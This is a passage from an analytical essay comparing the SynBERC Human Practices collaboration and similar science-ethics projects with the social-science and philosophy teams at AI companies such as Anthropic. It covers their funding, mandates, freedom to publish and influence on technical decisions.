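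Fisher taught the method with the example of a doctoral student who had remarked that an experimental material was "messy". The laboratory's director had specified only that material, but Fisher and the student spent several weeks discussing the reasons for it and possible alternatives. The student switched to a material that was better for both the experiment and the environment, and the change opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

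The ten researchers were doctoral students from nine universities in six countries, and each was to study two comparable laboratories. Fisher and Guston (2011) write in *STIR*, their annual report to the NSF, that scientists typically began by denying that they made decisions. One director told a researcher named Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here," but one of the people she worked with later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

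Some laboratories also changed what they did. After Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, questioned one group's safety practices, several members began wearing lab coats again. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates got much more revealing results after switching from the wet cycle to the dry one, an idea that came up during the exercise. Another stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about it. The meeting settled nothing, and he said the whole discussion might have been a "waste of time". He later worked with his visitor on an article defending such discussions.

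These changes are small, and Fisher and Guston picked the examples for a report to their funder, though they included some awkward ones. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and suggested that these were the ones connected to a student's own research motivations.

Stavrianakis makes a similar main criticism: he thinks the method served the scientists' existing aims and never produced a problem that both sides shared. In a Basel laboratory, he worked with a postdoctoral researcher who wanted to make an antibiotic cheaply, in a project that had begun as a response to drug-resistant infections. Few companies were investing in antibiotics. When the two reached the box for alternatives on the sheet they were filling in, the researcher suggested approaching cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. He saw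 no conflict between this and the original purpose. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later, he learned that a large pharmaceutical company had hired the researcher.

The researchers also disagreed about what they were looking for. At a 2010 workshop, Schuurbiers presented cases in which, he argued, scientists had begun to reflect on the research system itself. Fisher was unconvinced and asked why he should care if it led to nothing. Stavrianakis took this to show that reflection counted only if it changed the research. He also quotes Fisher worrying that they were "simply doing the modern project better".

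Stavrianakis was Rabinow's student and colleague and took his standard for a worthwhile collaboration from Rabinow and Bennett's book, so he was judging STIR partly by SynBERC's ambitions. Fisher and Guston report his work more favorably, saying that one scientist came to think ethics could "work well together" with science. Both accounts may be right, as the scientist could have warmed to ethics once it no longer threatened her research.

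Stavrianakis's fieldwork in Basel is also a small test of whether the Berkeley group was impossible to work with. One scientist there told him, "I don't need any justification," and walked off, but he finished his study without anything like the quarrel at SynBERC. He had the same training as the others at Berkeley but a much more limited task.

We cannot attribute STIR's easier reception to the sheet of paper alone. Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping the Integrative Field*, note several differences between the two programmes. Human Practices introduced values that its researchers thought the laboratories lacked, whereas STIR tried to draw out values already there. STIR had a semi-structured method, while the Berkeley group changed its approach from place to place. STIR also did not depend on its hosts for money, and its visits were short, so a director who disliked the visitor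 could wait for the visit to end.

### Britain and the student competition

Scientists outside SynBERC also complained that social scientists' work was unreadable. In *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016) draw on more than 48 researcher-years of work with synthetic biologists, much of it in Britain. Like Rabinow, they object that scientists who call their writing opaque leave their own papers inaccessible to outsiders. They see this double standard as a sign of unequal power. Even in the best collaborations, they found the same one-sided learning as at SynBERC.

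These social scientists found themselves moving between the roles of outside critic and colleague, and others often expected them to predict harms or to be "yes men". Their five rules of thumb are to experiment jointly, take risks, reflect together on the collaboration, discuss goals that are not shared, and be good neighbours. In practice, this means that scientists should commit to experimenting before the grant is awarded, and that social scientists should often refuse last-minute invitations. Good neighbours stay close and disagree openly, but they don't have to "get on board" with the project. They argue that hiding one's aims becomes unbearable in a long collaboration, so being frank is usually worthwhile even if it sometimes ends the relationship.

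Balmer and colleagues offer these rules as lessons from experience and have not tested them. They also concede that rules of conduct cannot remove obstacles that come from how universities, funders and governments distribute power.

The 2010 iGEM team at Sheffield came closer to what Rabinow had wanted. Balmer and Bulpin helped its six students draw "sociotechnical circuits", maps that used electrical engineering symbols for the people and equipment in their project. They drew an adviser who had discouraged an idea as a resistor, and one who had helped it along as an amplifier. While making these maps, the team's leader noticed how much he was doing alone and brought two others into designing the DNA sequences. But the split between the students in the laboratory and those doing the mathematical modelling remained, and the students decided that it made sense under time pressure.

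Conditions at Sheffield were unusually good. One of the investigators on the grant was a sociologist who had worked with several of the science advisers for years, and Balmer had equal standing with those advisers. The social scientists had also adopted the engineers' notation. The project was a modest success, but the social scientists judged it themselves, and they were working with undergraduates who had no laboratories or reputations to defend.

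"Human practices" began to narrow in iGEM before the competition introduced its prize. In 2007 Kristin Fuller, a social science student on the Berkeley team, kept a notebook on everyday life in the laboratory but ended up working on the team's intellectual property. Human practices also counted towards a gold medal from 2008 and towards silver from 2013, according to iGEM's *Human Practices History*. In 2015 the organisers split the prize in two, one for education and public engagement and the other for work that feeds back into a team's project. The second is closer to what Rabinow and Bennett intended. iGEM credits them with the term but admits that few people outside the competition use it.

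Medals explain much of the spread of the term "human practices" within iGEM, because teams took up a task that they could finish in a season and that judges would reward. Balmer and Bulpin found that by 2010 a team had to produce and characterise working biological parts before human practices could count towards a gold medal, and one student saw no point in worrying about ethics until the team had done so.

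### What each explanation accounts for

*Unequal power* explains why the social scientists did most of the adapting nearly everywhere. They learned the biology, looked for allies in industry and rewrote their work in the engineers' terms. It does not explain why SynBERC broke down when other projects with a similar imbalance kept going. It also fits the nanotechnology centres only if power means a say in the laboratory's decisions, because the centres had money but it did not get them that say.

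*An undefined mandate* explains how the two sides could start on good terms and discover only later that they wanted different things. It also fits how the NSF first encouraged Rabinow to experiment and later faulted the result. But with a clearer mandate, the two sides might only have disagreed sooner, in 2006, and Rabinow might then have declined to join. The explanation also fits the BIOFAB less well, because Bennett and the directors had agreed on several outcomes there and still fell out.

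The *unusable work* explanation accounts for why so few people read Bennett's reports, and why a sheet of paper and a circuit diagram had more success. It cannot explain what happened to Maurer. The engineers were not always confused, either, since Arkin understood Bennett's question about natural law well enough to reject it.

The particular people involved probably explain some of the bitterness, and the programme grew after Rabinow left. But his successors also changed the work, so we cannot tell whether the new leadership or the new work led to the growth. The British researchers met many of the same frustrations with different people on both sides.

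A combination of the first two explanations fits best. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to question the aims of the research, while the centre wanted help in achieving them. The vague mandate hid this disagreement for a while, and once it was in the open, the biologists, the companies and the NSF had the power to settle it. More readable reports and more tactful people might have made the parting less bitter, but none of these projects shows a laboratory agreeing to have its aims questioned for long.

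## How far does the case apply to ethics and social-science teams in AI labs?

Nobody seems to have applied the SynBERC case to AI companies at any length, so the comparison here is an inference from what happened at Berkeley and from what journalists, former staff and the companies themselves report about AI labs. It covers the people in something like Rabinow's position, who are social scientists studying how the products affect people and philosophers helping to decide how the products should behave. It leaves out most AI safety staff, a much larger group of engineers working on technical problems.

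### The teams in late 2026

The team that most resembles Human Practices is Societal Impacts at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Deep Ganguli, who came from a research institute at Stanford, started it alone. Field (2025) reports in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article for The Verge, that by December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli told Field that the team's job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise. Field found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors.

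In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, together with its economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of its models' capabilities. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute. Anthropic promised to report "candidly" and to let what it learned from workers and communities inform how the whole company acts. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* described the Institute as closer to "a policy intelligence unit" than to a conventional safety team. The social scientists have kept their name, though, and in November 2026 they still had their own page, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*.

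The philosophers are more scattered. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) listed four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in March. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Joe Carlsmith had joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

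OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but that team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so it is a poor match for Rabinow's. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) mentions two older cases that are closer. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru in 2020, while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of increasingly large language models. In 2023 Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual ethics workers into product teams. That defence should worry anyone who recommends embedding ethics workers to bring them closer to technical teams, because a company can also use embedding to justify not having an ethics team.

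### Money, questions and results

| | Rabinow's group at SynBERC | Societal Impacts at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who can remove the team? | The NSF paid, through the centre. It also reviewed the work and demanded a new leader. | The company does both. |
| Who defines the questions? | Mostly the group, with the NSF's early encouragement. | Mostly the team. Executives rarely assign projects, Field reports. |
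| What must it deliver? | Nobody said at first. Later, practical advice and security work. | Research, and tools that other teams use. |
| Can it publish unwelcome findings? | Yes, including a whole book, although Endy held back some of Bennett's BIOFAB drafts. | It has done so, but its work needs the company's approval. |
| Can it change a technical decision? | Hardly ever, and only by persuasion. | Sometimes, again by persuasion. |

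On paper, Rabinow was better protected than an AI lab's social scientists, who work for the organisation they are supposed to be candid about. A public agency paid for his work and outsiders reviewed it. But outside review protects a team only if the reviewer values what the team does, and Rabinow lost the leadership because of the NSF's review.

Anthropic has a weaker form of outside review than a site visit on which funding depends. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the company's assessment of itself, with closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep it to its mission. The commercial pressure has also grown. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing its allies in the safety movement.

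Rabinow also had a professorship to go back to. A social scientist who falls out with an AI company loses a salary and may lose the freedom to talk about the dispute. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, 不懂经 (2026) notes that companies may require people who leave to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep shares they have already earned. The Berkeley group's question about "careerism and stock options" would also be more awkward to ask in an AI lab, where the person asking it may well have stock options too.

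The Anthropic team is free to choose its own questions, much as Rabinow was in 2006. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once sent Ganguli a message proposing a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do one. This suggests that he was not interfering in the team's choices, but also that he was not following its work closely. The team's freedom depends on goodwill, as the NSF's encouragement of Rabinow did.

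The two groups differ most in what they produce. The Anthropic team built Clio, a tool that groups conversations with Claude by topic so that staff can see how people use the model without reading individual chats. Clio is the kind of direct help that Bennett resented being asked for, and teams across the company now rely on it.

### What kind of ethics work do engineers respect?

Widder's study suggests that this has a drawback. Between early 2021 and late 2023, Widder interviewed 75 people who build or contest AI systems, usually for about an hour and without a fixed list of questions. Most worked for companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and the rest were mainly open-source contributors, academics and activists. When Widder asked which tasks felt like a chore, the most common answer was the paperwork for releasing a new system, including ethics questionnaires and "model cards",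 short standard documents that describe a model. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product and was then given that work for every later product.

Widder found that ethics work gained some standing when people automated it or presented it as quantitative. Colleagues tended to discount objections based on personal experience. Most of the people Widder spoke to were not ethics staff, so this is evidence about how engineers see ethics tasks more than about specialist teams. Widder found participants partly through personal referrals, so we can't estimate from the study how common these attitudes are.

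Later work is consistent with this but does not settle how much the specialists achieve. In *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 literature review, Ruster lists the power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers and finds that technical tools do not address all of them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) says it is unclear whether corporate ethics jobs lead to robust change or to "ad-hoc ethics". It still argues for having such people, because without firm regulation or outside auditing they are the first line of defence.

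Anthropic's social scientists work largely with numbers, which may be part of why their colleagues use their work. Ganguli told Field that most of the team's research had addressed questions with clear-cut answers. Clio can show that someone asked Claude for advice about a marriage, but not what happened afterwards. The team planned to add more surveys and interviews, and has since published a study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. It is too early to know whether engineers will take unwelcome findings from interviews as seriously as those from quantitative data.

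### Unwelcome findings and technical decisions

The team has published findings that did not flatter the company. With Clio, it found that people were using Claude to write explicit sexual stories, and that a network of bots was using the free version to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic's safety filters had missed the bots, and the company improved its detection of coordinated misuse. Ganguli said he had never felt unsupported by the leadership in four years.

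This is better than anything Bennett could report from the BIOFAB, but it is still a fairly easy test, because Anthropic did not want to keep the spammers. A harder test would be a finding that a popular and profitable feature harms the people who like it, and Field does not describe such a case. Field's interviews are also limited, because public relations staff stayed throughout the visit to Anthropic's offices and refused a request to see the team's desks.

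The team has mostly influenced technical decisions in the same helpful way. It ran tests of election misuse, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit on an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic made some changes after comparing their rules with its own. Even so, most members told Field they would like the company to use their research more, especially in its products. Anthropic now says on the team's page that it acts on the findings by changing Claude's behaviour, its tests and its products, but does not say how often.

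Anthropic's economists have an ambition closer to Rabinow's. In September 2026 Peter McCrory, the chief economist, said that the economics team wanted to find out whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not" (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). If they succeeded, they would change what the engineers are trying to build, which nobody in Human Practices managed. The effort would also be a good test of the company, because customers may pay more for AI that replaces people.

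### Writing part of the product

Rabinow's team at SynBERC had no role like that of the philosophers who work on Claude's constitution. An ethicist there could tell a biologist what was wrong with a project, but could not design any part of the yeast's genome. A philosopher who drafts part of the text that guides a model helps make the product, and the job is defined well enough that the philosopher and the lab both know what to expect. This removes much of the ambiguity that hurt SynBERC.

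A text that engineers train a model on can affect how the model treats the person it is talking to, but not whether the company trains a larger model next year, or when and to whom it releases one. In Rabinow and Bennett's terms, a philosopher who gives engineers such a text is cooperating. The work would become collaboration if the engineers also came to see their own aims differently, and only people inside the company could tell us whether that happens.

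People who advise a lab from outside know less about how it uses their advice. Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morals of its models but, according to 不懂经, declined to say how their views affected its decisions. One of the thinkers wondered whether the company simply wanted a religious endorsement. Bennett had a similar suspicion about the funders of synthetic biology.

### A harm found shortly before release

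Suppose a lab is three weeks from releasing a chatbot that remembers everything a user has told it. In a trial, its social scientists find that lonely users come back much more often when the memory is on. In interviews, several of these users say they now see less of their friends. The sample is small, and nobody can yet say whether the memory is the cause. The trial also shows that the memory feature increases subscription sales.

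Under an arrangement like SynBERC's, the team hears of the feature when it is nearly finished, because no one had to tell it sooner. It writes a long report about companionship and dependence, which one engineer reads closely. The product director asks for something usable, perhaps a warning message. The team answers that a warning would avoid the main question of why the company wants people to come back so often. The objection is reasonable, but the director has a deadline, and no rule specifies who must respond to the report or by when. The company releases the chatbot on schedule, and at the next review someone describes the team's work as too observational.

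Synberc's later investigators wrote their 2019 memo with NSF centres in mind, so its advice needs some adapting for a company. A social scientist would help lead the project from the first proposal. That person could have raised the subject of lonely users while the feature was still a sketch, and the trial could have measured friendships from the start. Some of the team's budget would come from outside the product division. A paid broker would turn the finding into choices an engineer can act on, such as leaving the memory off by default or releasing it to a few thousand people while the interviews continue. Social scientists would also sit on the panel that reviews the project, and the director would have to explain the decision to them.

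The company would probably find the harm months earlier, when the feature is easy to change. But the director could still release it unchanged, because these measures leave the final decision with the people responsible for revenue.

According to *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (2024), social scientists and machine learning experts working together on internal research at Facebook and Instagram found that simple adjustments to how the feeds promote engaging posts could reduce the damage to teenagers' mental health. The company closed the teams and never adopted the changes at scale because they also reduced advertising revenue, not because the goals were vague or the report was unreadable.

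To guard against this, a lab could decide before the trial what result would delay the release. It could also promise to let the team publish the result whatever the director decides. Executives would agree to both more readily before they knew how many subscriptions were at stake.

### Staying or leaving

Bennett left the BIOFAB because he thought honesty required it. In the autumn of 2026, many people at AI labs were also considering leaving. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 9 September over the risk of human extinction. His resignation set off a surge of public attention, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs, which build the most advanced models.

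Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The letter also describes how people persuade themselves to stay. Bengio spent years believing the dangers were remote and that others would deal with them, because this allowed the work to go on. The letter is also a recruitment appeal for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio therefore has a stake in people leaving, but some of those who leave would also have somewhere to go.

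Bengio grants the main counterargument, that staff have far more information and resources than the public. Ganguli had already given much the same reason for preferring Anthropic to a university, namely that the usage data are there. Another common argument is that less conscientious people would replace those who leave. Benton (2026) reports in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers fear this.

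SynBERC offers some support for that fear. After Rabinow lost his leadership role, the centre carried on and seems to have dropped his question about what the science was for. He had stayed for most of a year after he was replaced, but that did not keep the question alive, which suggests that staying preserves influence only for people who still have some.

Benton tried a third course, leaving Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton wants companies to disclose more and submit to outside assessment, arguing that an AI company could now lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Outside critics are of limited use if they cannot find out what is happening inside the companies.

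Some of the former employees interviewed by New York Magazine thought that research on job losses and social change was better done outside the companies. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave external researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. If labs made such access routine and let others choose the researchers, Ganguli's best reason for working inside would be much weaker. Philosophers face a different choice from social scientists, because no outside organisation can give them a comparable job. A constitution for Claude has an effect only if Anthropic trains the model on it, so a philosopher who resigns gives up that influence altogether.
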